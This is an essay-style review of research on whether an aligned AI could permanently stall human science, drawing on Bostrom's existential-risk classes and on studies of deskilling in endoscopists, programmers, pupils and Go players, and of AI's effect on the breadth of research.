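# Could an Aligned AI Permanently Stall Human Scientific Progress, and Would That Be a Catastrophe?

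## The question and the terms it depends on

Science has so far been a human activity, and it has advanced only as fast as people learned how to do it and wanted to find things out. Could artificial intelligence end that, even if it does exactly what people ask? The question involves AI safety, the philosophy of science, and the study of threats to humanity's long-term future.

The worry is easiest to see in a case where an AI system works as intended, answering every scientific question correctly and willingly. A doctor asks why a treatment fails in some patients and gets the reason, along with a better treatment. A student asks for the proof of a theorem and gets one at the right level. The system also suggests good scientific questions, so over some decades people stop asking their own, and eventually no living person has designed an experiment. Cures and discoveries keep coming. Could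 a society reach that state and stay in it? If it did, would that be a catastrophe, or only a change in who does the work?

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, start from a starker scenario, in which an oracle gives correct answers without explanations. They think most people would use its answers, and should. But nobody in a world that relied on it could say why a vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle went away. They assume the AI is more competent than humans but take no position on whether it shares human values. In the scenario above, the AI has both superior competence and human values, which makes the worry harder to defend, but more interesting if it can be defended.

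### What alignment leaves open

An aligned AI is one that reliably does what the people it serves want, though researchers also use the word in several other ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) borrows a list of possible targets from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These targets can conflict in a single request. A student who tells a system to write an essay has given a clear instruction, but may have an equally clear interest in learning to write.

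If every bad result of using AI counts as proof of misalignment, then an aligned AI cannot do harm by definition, and no evidence is needed to answer the question. Großmann argues against inferring misalignment from outcomes in this way. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and transformers later severely harmed society. Judged by what people wanted and knew in 2000, the system had done its job. Whoever assesses alignment must therefore set the standard beforehand, and a system that meets it can still contribute to an outcome that everyone regrets.

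One person's short-term and long-term wishes can conflict. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe a user who wants a quick answer now but would also like to understand the subject over the years. A system that always gives the quick answer may keep the user from developing that understanding. It could instead ask someone with a page of notes what they think of the structure before offering to turn the notes into an essay. But Marchal and colleagues expect friction, since people may find a system that nudges them toward critical thought unhelpful or pedantic.

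It can also happen between people, and that case matters more for science. A researcher who asks the system, and skips working the problem out, saves a week. The lost week would have produced things of use mostly to others, such as a trained assistant or a written-up dead end, and no individual request to the system registers their absence. Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, may be a small real instance. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a documented 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on the site as partial evidence for an effect of this kind. A programmer who asks a chatbot in private gets an answer, and the public archive gets nothing. (The figure shows that programmers leave less behind for others. It does not show that they know less.)

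Großmann makes the general claim that alignment does not compose, meaning that systems that are each aligned can form a collective that is not. The experimental support is thin. In one supporting study, groups of AI agents built from models trained to follow a written constitution met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on the constitution's ethical principles. Großmann concedes that none of the studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

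*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a bolder argument about whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people's labour and thought. If AI removes that dependence, those systems can drift away from what people want even while every AI in them follows its instructions faithfully. One mechanism starts before automation arrives. Once people expect machines to take over a task, they and their employers stop investing in the skill, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues apply their argument to the economy, culture and the state. They mention that analogous arguments could be made about research but do not develop them.

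Nobody yet knows how far such effects would go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, calls the society-wide consequences of eroded individual autonomy "highly speculative" and notes the lack of good methods for measuring them. It also notes that any remedy is difficult because people hand work to AI for convenience, so a rule that made them do without it would go against their own incentives. An AI that serves people's current wishes has no obvious reason to impose such a rule.

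### Three things that can stall

"Scientific progress" can mean several things, and AI could advance some of them while slowing others. *Total knowledge* is everything that humans or machines have established, whether or not a person understands it. *Human understanding* is people's ability to explain, challenge and build on what is known. *Human inquiry* is people choosing questions and finding the answers themselves. A *stall* is a lasting halt or near-halt in one of these, so a claim that science has stalled is unclear unless it specifies which one.

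Philosophers of science distinguish knowledge from understanding. As Heidari and Mohseni put it, a person can gain knowledge by being told something, but to understand it they must grasp it themselves. In chess, for example, the best engines play at a level no human can match, and *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) observes that their calculations do not map onto the concepts human players think with. Similarly, AI might one day produce scientific theories that predict experimental results extremely well but that no human can understand.

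Any one of the three can stop while the others continue. Suppose AI systems keep designing better drugs for a disease, and doctors keep running their own trials to find out which drug suits which patient, but nobody ever works out why any of the drugs works. Total knowledge and human inquiry would be growing, but human understanding would have stalled. Something close to this has happened in medicine. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism.

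If the systems instead explained each new drug well enough for doctors to follow the explanation and find fault with it, but no human investigated anything, human inquiry would stall while the other two grew. (People might not stay good at finding fault if they never did any research, but that is an empirical question the definitions leave open.) If the systems stopped after filling an enormous archive, generations of doctors could spend their careers working out for themselves why the old results hold. They would be inquiring and coming to understand, but total knowledge would stall because they would add nothing that the archive did not already contain.

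### What counts as an existential catastrophe

People who study humanity's long-term prospects use "catastrophe" in a demanding sense. They usually cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic ..." of its potential for desirable development. Bostrom sorts these catastrophes into four classes, all defined in terms of *technological maturity*, which means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level.

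| Class | What happens | What it takes to apply the label |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Facts |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives and never gets to technological maturity | Facts |
| Flawed realization | Humanity gets there, but irreversibly achieves only a small part of the possible value | Facts and a value judgment |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity gets there with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good | Facts and a value judgment |

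Technological maturity is far beyond our present capabilities. Bostrom presumes that a mature civilization could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. A civilization counts as mature if it can develop such technologies quickly, even if it never does. In a note, he says that a superintelligent machine civilization with this ability would already qualify.

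That remark follows from his use of "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*. "Intelligent" covers anything capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He uses the word this way because the boundary of a biological species need not be the boundary of what is valuable, so descendants who had changed beyond recognition might be doing very well. He does not explicitly call machines a form of life, but one of his examples of humanity reaching maturity is a future in which machine intelligence has replaced biological intelligence, so he evidently includes them. If machines keep making discoveries, then humanity in Bostrom's sense does too, and a stall in human inquiry alone is not permanent stagnation.

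The only class that could still apply is flawed realization. A future qualifies if its flaw can't feasibly be repaired and it contains only a small part of the value it could have held. Bostrom's examples include a world that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks "some other crucial ingredient". Whether people finding things out for themselves could be such an ingredient depends on what human inquiry is worth, which is a question of values rather than facts.

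Bostrom also imagines a fully reliable genie, very much like an aligned AI, that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, he argues, a serious existential risk would remain, because people might choose a future that seemed best at the time but was in fact dismally flawed. The genie's reliability would not reduce that risk, and if anything would add to it by removing accidents that might have saved people from their choice.

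Bostrom grades risks by scope, from a single person to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable through endurable to crushing. An existential catastrophe is at the far end of both scales. The world wars were not existential catastrophes, and a century in which medical research stopped and then resumed would not be one either, though an enormous number of people could die as a result.

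Bostrom sets the bar so high because of how many people could live in the future. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, and a life lasts about a hundred years, then 10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2 = 10^16 lives are still to come. He regards that figure as conservative because it leaves out space. Compared with totals like these, a pause hardly matters, and he would call even a delay of several million years brief if civilization eventually puts most of the resources within its reach to good use. This argument rests on the assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a life matters equally whenever it occurs. Someone who rejects them may give a lost century of science much more weight. Bostrom's definition also doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad, because one could in principle be good if it prevented a worse one.

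### What a "yes" has to establish

Anyone who thinks aligned AI could cause a catastrophe of this kind by ending human science must hold that something stalls, that it cannot be restarted, and that the loss is drastic.

A claim that science has stalled needs to specify whether it means total knowledge, human understanding or human inquiry, because these fail in different ways and matter for different reasons. A slow decade does not count as a stall, nor does little progress in one field while others flourish.

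Permanence is a separate claim and needs its own mechanism. Bostrom similarly argues that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse of civilization must explain why nobody would rebuild it. He adds that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely it is to end, in either progress or decline. Aligned AI makes permanence harder to explain in one respect, because a system that does what people want would presumably teach research to anyone who asked. An argument for permanence has to explain why nobody would ask, or why asking would no longer help by then.

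"Drastic" here means large compared with what could otherwise have been. Someone could accept that human inquiry might end permanently but deny that this would destroy most of what makes the future worth having. They would answer yes to the first half of the question and no to the second.

Four routes might lead to a permanent stall. The first is loss of skill. Practised people can lose an ability through disuse, which is called *deskilling*, and learners can fail to acquire it because AI did the work that would have taught them. The second is loss of independent judgment, or *epistemic independence*, which is the ability to form and check beliefs without relying on a single source. Marchal and colleagues raise a related possibility, that a system which solves problems before anyone has put them into words could erode curiosity. The third is loss of incentive. People might keep both their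 skill and their judgment but see no point in working for five years on a problem that a machine will solve the same day. The fourth is prohibition, where people are able and eager to do research but someone stops them. Bostrom's example of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, and he suggests that ubiquitous surveillance might make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

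## Endoscopists, programmers and Go players: what AI assistance does to individual skill

Loss of skill is the easiest of the four routes to test, because researchers can take the AI away and measure what people can still do. They have done this with doctors, programmers, schoolchildren and lawyers, and have made a similar comparison using seventy years of professional Go games. Some groups got worse without the AI, some stayed the same, and the Go players got much better. The reasons for these differences matter for science.

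### Doctors who already had the skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate means fewer cancers later. Many clinics now use computer-aided detection, an AI system that analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious.

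In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The doctors had the tool on some days and not on others, as Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* explains. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

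Patients weren't assigned at random, so a seasonal effect, an existing trend or a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma that younger patients had. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma after the AI arrived were 0.69 times the odds before. Budzyń and Romańczyk told *GI & Hepatology News*, in an interview on The Hospitalist's website, that they saw the drop in several centres and in most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One bad clinic therefore can't explain the drop, but a difference between patients who came on AI days and those who came on other days might.

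Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that constant exposure to AI leaves doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's box may look less hard without it. That habit might disappear within weeks of switching the system off, whereas a forgotten skill would need retraining.

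Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing this. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a rougher indicator than the adenoma detection rate. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it barely changed. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. They suggest that the Polish effect may fade once AI is removed,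 since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days.

This is encouraging but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval in the Polish study was 0.53 to 0.89. The two studies measured different things, but the intervals overlap, so a modest loss would be compatible with both. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came about seventeen months after the first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did no more than 25 examinations in that phase.

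A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues is consistent with the Norwegian one. Detection rates without AI held steady after the system was introduced, and the doctors who were best at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues caution that, over three years, doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to AI.

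A more straightforward case of forgetting comes from accounting and involves no AI. Scientific American describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade, much longer than the three months of AI use in the clinic. When the accountants lost the system, they found they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

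### Learners who never gain it

The doctors and accountants had skills to lose, but a beginner who hands the work to AI may never acquire them. The two problems look alike in a test without AI, but they have different remedies. Someone who is out of practice can often regain the skill and knows roughly what good work is like, while someone who never learned it would have to learn it from the start and may not notice that anything is missing. Failure to learn is also the more serious long-term threat to human inquiry, because every practised researcher eventually retires and someone else must have learned the work by then.

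*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on programmers. The AI company Anthropic, which published a summary of the work, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write a correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

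The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and some of its members spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant. The group that coded by hand made more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think this group probably learned to debug by fixing them.

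The average hides a large split within the AI group. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of working with the assistant.

| How they used the AI | Programmers | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
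| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started by asking questions, ended by handing over all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Weighting each group's average by its size gives about 69% for the twelve programmers in the top three rows, slightly better than those who worked by hand. The other twelve, who let the AI do the thinking, averaged about 33%, so they account for all of the harm. But these programmers chose how to work, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and a quiz taken minutes after the task can't measure what anyone remembers a month later.

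*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a mathematics experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school. The researchers decided which kind of AI, if any, each pupil got, which avoids the problem of self-selection. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the pupils had four ninety-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Others used a version that gave hints but held back the answer, and a third group had no AI. All the pupils then took a test on their own.

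KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% worse on the test. Pupils with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and scored about the same as those without AI. The hints prevented the harm but didn't produce any extra learning. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the tutor had more than doubled what the class knew. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about how much they had learned.

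A study in China found a similar pattern over a much longer period than four sessions. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026) describes a working paper by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, who tracked 26,811 secondary pupils over thirty months. AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut the time spent on homework by about a third, while scores in exams without AI fell by 20%.

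Learning with AI doesn't always go this way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with detection AI later did better colonoscopies. The sample is very small, and the doctors may have differed in other ways. Still, the result makes sense, because a detection system marks something on the screen and leaves the doctor to handle the camera and decide what to do. In that respect it is closer to the hinting tutor than to the chatbot that gives the answer.

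A society could take a long time to notice that people are failing to acquire skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show people applying the skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether newcomers are gaining any. A software company whose senior staff are good at checking AI-written code may do well for years while its junior staff learn very little. Controlled experiments do measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper therefore argues that the usual data would be a poor way to find out whether AI erodes learning across society, not that AI has been shown to do so.

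### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Within about a year, several programs were stronger than any human. If being surpassed by machines discourages people or dulls their skills, professional Go players should have been among the first to show it.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. To judge each move they used KataGo, a superhuman program that can estimate a player's chance of winning from any position. KataGo chose its own best move in the same position, and the researchers compared the two:

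Decision quality = 100% − (chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the human's move)

If the program's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97%. To score a game's novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence no earlier game in the archive had contained, and subtracted that move's number from 60, because they studied only the first sixty moves. A game that first differed from every earlier game at move 10 scored 50, and one that did so at move 20 scored 40.

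The quality of Go players' decisions hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty also rose, though one would expect it to fall gradually, because every game adds to the known sequences and makes it harder to play a new one. Before the superhuman programs, novel moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones in comparable positions. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap. These gains are small for a single move, but they add up over the roughly thirty moves each player makes in the first sixty.

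Players could have achieved much of this by memorizing what the programs did, so Shin and colleagues tested that possibility in several ways. About 40% of the human moves matched the program's choice, but the improvement remained when the researchers excluded them. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, so players had no memorized answer to give. It also rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's best line. To test whether players were copying the AI's new moves, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games the AI played against itself and dated them just before the superhuman programs appeared. Human moves that matched these would no longer count as new, yet the trend in novelty hardly changed.

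Memorization therefore can't be the full explanation, though it may well be part of it. The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, although the timing is hard to explain otherwise. It also measures how well people choose moves, which is only part of human understanding. A player may have developed a better sense of where to put a stone without being able to explain why.

Chess players went through a milder version of this decades earlier. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites work by Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Most of the gain went to weaker players, and ratings at world-champion level stayed flat. Elite Go players seem to have benefited more from AI.

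Professionals could be playing better even as fewer people want to become professionals, and Shin and colleagues didn't study how many people took up Go or gave it up. They did compare players with their own earlier games, so the departure of weak players is unlikely to explain the rise in quality. Yao has participation figures for competitive programming, where people race to solve set problems. On the website Codeforces, users who had entered their first rated contest before 2019 made about 62 practice submissions a quarter before ChatGPT came out and 33 afterwards. Many of them would have finished university and taken jobs by then, which may explain the drop. Users who started after mid-2021, when AI coding tools were already arriving, made about 79 a quarter in both periods.

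### Why the outcomes diverge

Go professionals can study with a program but must compete without it. Their prize money and reputation depend on what they can do alone, so having the program solve a practice position doesn't help them unless they learn from it. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, by contrast, had instructions to finish a task as quickly as they could. They knew a quiz was coming, but their careers didn't depend on it.

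Yao turns this difference into a small model. A learner's unaided skill *z* depends on their own effort *e* and their use of AI *a*:

z = L(e, a), with L(0, a) = 0

AI makes each hour of effort more productive, so a learner who practises with it ends up more skilled than one who practises without it. But a learner who makes no effort gains no skill, however good the AI's work looks. Since effort has a cost, κ, a learner will make it when

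V × Pr(z ≥ z̄) > κ

where *V* is the value of passing a test that forbids AI, *z̄* is the pass mark and Pr(z ≥ z̄) is the chance of reaching it. For a Go professional *V* is close to an entire career. If nobody ever tests unaided skill, *V* is zero and the learner has no reason in this model to practise at all. (Real people also practise because they enjoy it, or because they want to understand, and the model leaves that out.)

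To test the idea, Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces doesn't prevent AI use, but some users also compete in the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, where AI is barred from the supervised finals. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so Yao looked for signs it would probably leave in practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among users who had not reached those finals, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, by about 6% of the average rating gain. Yao found no significant link among users who had reached the finals. Among collegiate finalists who had started in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI pattern tended to be on teams that scored higher in the AI-free final.

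This fits the model, but the evidence is fairly weak. The link with higher scores narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), and solving more problems at the first attempt may also be a sign of talent. Yao also can't tell whether the contests make people practise properly or only pick out those who would have done so anyway. Using AI-free exams to protect skill would work only if the exams change how people practise.

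Feedback probably matters as well as incentives. A Go player who overestimates their own strength soon starts losing games. The Turkish pupils got no such correction during practice, when the chatbot's help made them look more skilled than they were.

### From these groups to scientists

Like Go players, scientists train for years, most of them care about the subject, and the best compete fiercely. Their rewards differ, though, because journals and funders mostly judge the finished paper, and a researcher who produced it with AI can get the same credit as one who worked alone. A doctoral student may face an oral examination, but after that a scientist might never again have to show what they can do unaided. Scientists also get slower feedback. They may need years to discover that they chose a research question badly, whereas a Go player can lose a game within hours of a bad move.

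Patent lawyers are a closer comparison to scientists than schoolchildren are, since they also write long technical arguments for a living. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, ran a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers, which Yao summarizes. AI improved the drafts they wrote with it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than colleagues who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either badly or well. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If research works the same way, AI would leave some young scientists more capable than their teachers were at that age and others much less so, without either change showing up in the average.

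Shen and Tamkin worry about losing debugging skill because people need it to catch the AI's mistakes. That concern is weaker with a reliable, aligned system that makes few mistakes and is never switched off. A society with such a system could lose a good deal of unaided skill and still see total knowledge grow. Human inquiry could decline, though, because people who can't judge whether an experiment is any good aren't really doing research, even if every experiment they approve turns out well.

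Direct evidence about scientists is scarce. In *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) warn that overreliance on AI may deskill researchers, especially junior ones, but the experiment they cite, by Shen and Tamkin, was on programmers.

The largest study of researchers in training is about their writing. For *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) collected the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities between 2019 and May 2026. They ran the abstracts through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and checked on a sample of complete dissertations that an AI-written abstract was a fairly good indication of AI writing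 in the rest. They found no AI writing before 2023. In 2026 they found it in 29% of dissertations, while fewer than 5% disclosed any use of AI.

Gross and colleagues then used LinkedIn profiles to see where the graduates went. Compared with others from the same programme and year, those with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Gross and colleagues treat careers as a possible proxy for the quality of training, but it is a loose one. A student who has already decided to join a company has less reason to work hard on a dissertation that few people will read, and so might leave the writing to AI. In that case the career plan explains the AI use, and the student may be just as good a scientist. Plenty of excellent research also happens in industry.

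Nobody in the study took a test without AI, so it measures how much writing students hand over and can't show what they lose by it. Gross and colleagues argue that the loss could be serious, because writing forces a researcher to state ideas precisely and often exposes mistakes in logic or method. Fourie, in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, would say that it depends on which part of the writing the student delegates. Handing over the work of first putting a problem into words can produce a better text and leave its author a weaker judge. Help with English is less worrying, and Fourie expects researchers who write in a second language to gain the most from AI. That bears on the dissertations, because students from non-English-speaking countries used AI more. A detector sees only the finished text, and can't tell whether a student worked out an argument in Chinese and had AI put it into English or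 never worked it out at all. Interestingly, the link between AI writing and leaving academia was strongest among students from the United States, for whom language is the less likely explanation. (Gross and colleagues themselves used an AI model to draft parts of their paper, which they then substantially revised.)

AI could also eliminate the jobs in which young researchers learn. In economics, research assistants clean data, write code and run the first estimates, all of which AI can now do. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used language models to read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 NBER working papers from 2018 to October 2026. Research assistants were thanked in 40% of papers before ChatGPT and 37% after it. Acknowledgments depend on courtesy as well as hiring, and the decline mostly didn't occur in the fields where authors reported using AI. The exception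 is the NBER's series on statistical methods, where only 2 of the 28 papers from 2026 thanked an assistant and 8 reported using AI, but Wallsten picked it out after looking at every field, and the sample is small. Papers also come out well after the work behind them, so the assistants thanked in 2026 were often hired when AI was considerably less capable.

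## 41 million research papers: does AI narrow what scientists study and believe?

A field full of capable scientists could still stall if they all worked on the same few problems or all trusted the same source. Tests of individual skill wouldn't detect this. It could happen even if the AI weren't faulty, because each scientist might have good reasons to use a helpful system while the field as a whole studied fewer and fewer problems.

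### Measuring the breadth of a science

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest search for such an effect in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, among 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where much of the work on AI is about building it.

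The researchers trained a language model, BERT, to recognize AI use from titles and abstracts, and had experts label 1,320 papers by hand to check it. BERT's F1 score, which combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of true cases it found, was 0.875 out of 1. One of its mistakes was a geology paper with no AI in it, apparently picked because the text described uncertainty as "deep". BERT classified 310,957 papers as AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. The label covers a lot of older statistics, including principal component analysis, a century-old way of reducing many variables to a few.

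Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. Much of that gap probably reflects which scientists take up AI. The study counted anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI scientist, and a person with a hundred papers has had far more chances to write one than a person with three. The supplement makes a fairer comparison between scientists who started using AI in their third year and others who had done equally well until then but never used it. By their tenth year, the AI users were getting 24.45% more citations a year and publishing 9.61% more papers. These differences are much smaller, but they still give an ambitious young scientist a good reason to use AI.

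To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a second model that turns each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found the centre of the cloud, *c*, and measured how far away the most distant paper *p* was:

Knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖p − c‖ in the sample

They did the same with 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated this a thousand times. The median extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller. Their extent was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred sub-fields. This measure is fragile because a single outlying paper can determine a sample's result, but a second measure, based on how evenly the papers were spread, also indicated narrowing.

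The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied is stronger than the evidence supports, because the study compares AI papers with other papers, rather than science before AI with science after it. Papers that share any technique may also score as similar when a model compares their abstracts, because the abstracts describe the same technique. And a cluster of AI papers doesn't remove other papers from the record, so science as a whole narrows only if the AI papers replaced work that would have ranged more widely. The career rewards make that plausible, but nobody has measured it.

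Hao and colleagues think the cause is that AI needs a lot of data, so scientists who use it move toward topics where data already exist and away from questions about origins, for which there is often little to collect. AI use was more common in topics whose papers often mentioned data, and the correlation rose from 0.24 in the era of older machine learning to 0.43 in the era of language models. Earlier citations and funding had almost no relation to AI use. Counting mentions of data is a rough way to measure how much data a topic has, because papers that use AI are likely to mention data anyway.

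They also looked at whether scientists who build on the same paper take notice of one another. If *n* later papers cite an original, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among them. Where *k* is the number of pairs in which one paper cites the other,

Engagement = 2k / n(n − 1)

Ten citing papers make 45 pairs, so if nine of those pairs are linked, engagement is 20%. Papers that cited AI work scored 22% lower on this measure than papers that cited other work. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people gather around a popular finding without building on each other's work. AI teams also had fewer beginners, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89, which matters if people learn research by taking part in it. But junior scientists who used AI went on to lead projects 1.37 years sooner.

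How much a narrower focus hurts is unclear. Across sub-fields, breadth had almost no correlation with citations or with how far new work displaced old. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that breadth does no harm, but it also gives no sign that narrow sub-fields do worse. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and most of their evidence predates today's systems. When they repeated the analysis on papers from 2023 onwards, the results were similar but statistically weaker. A tool that finds patterns in existing data will naturally lead its users to such data, but an AI system that can propose a question and design the experiment need not steer them that way.

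### More papers, wider reading

Language models may even broaden what scientists read. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. It tracked researchers before and after traces of AI writing first appeared in their abstracts. Afterward, they cited books 11.9% more often, and the works they cited were on average about four months newer and slightly less well known.

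Those authors might have been more curious people to begin with. But in February 2023 Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing, when Google had nothing comparable in wide use. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visitors who reached the preprint server arXiv through each search engine. After the change, Bing users opened books there at a 26.3% higher rate relative to Google users, and also turned to newer and less-cited papers. This doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, because scientists can read widely and still study a narrow range of questions. It is evidence against the idea that AI must send everybody to the same famous papers.

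Adopters' output also rose, by 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences. The study can detect adoption only when an author posts a paper, so the adoption date it records may depend on how productive the author already was, and AI may not have caused all of the rise. The quality of the extra papers is harder to judge. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to get through peer review if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Editors and referees have long treated polished writing as a sign of careful work, and they are losing that sign as the number of papers grows.

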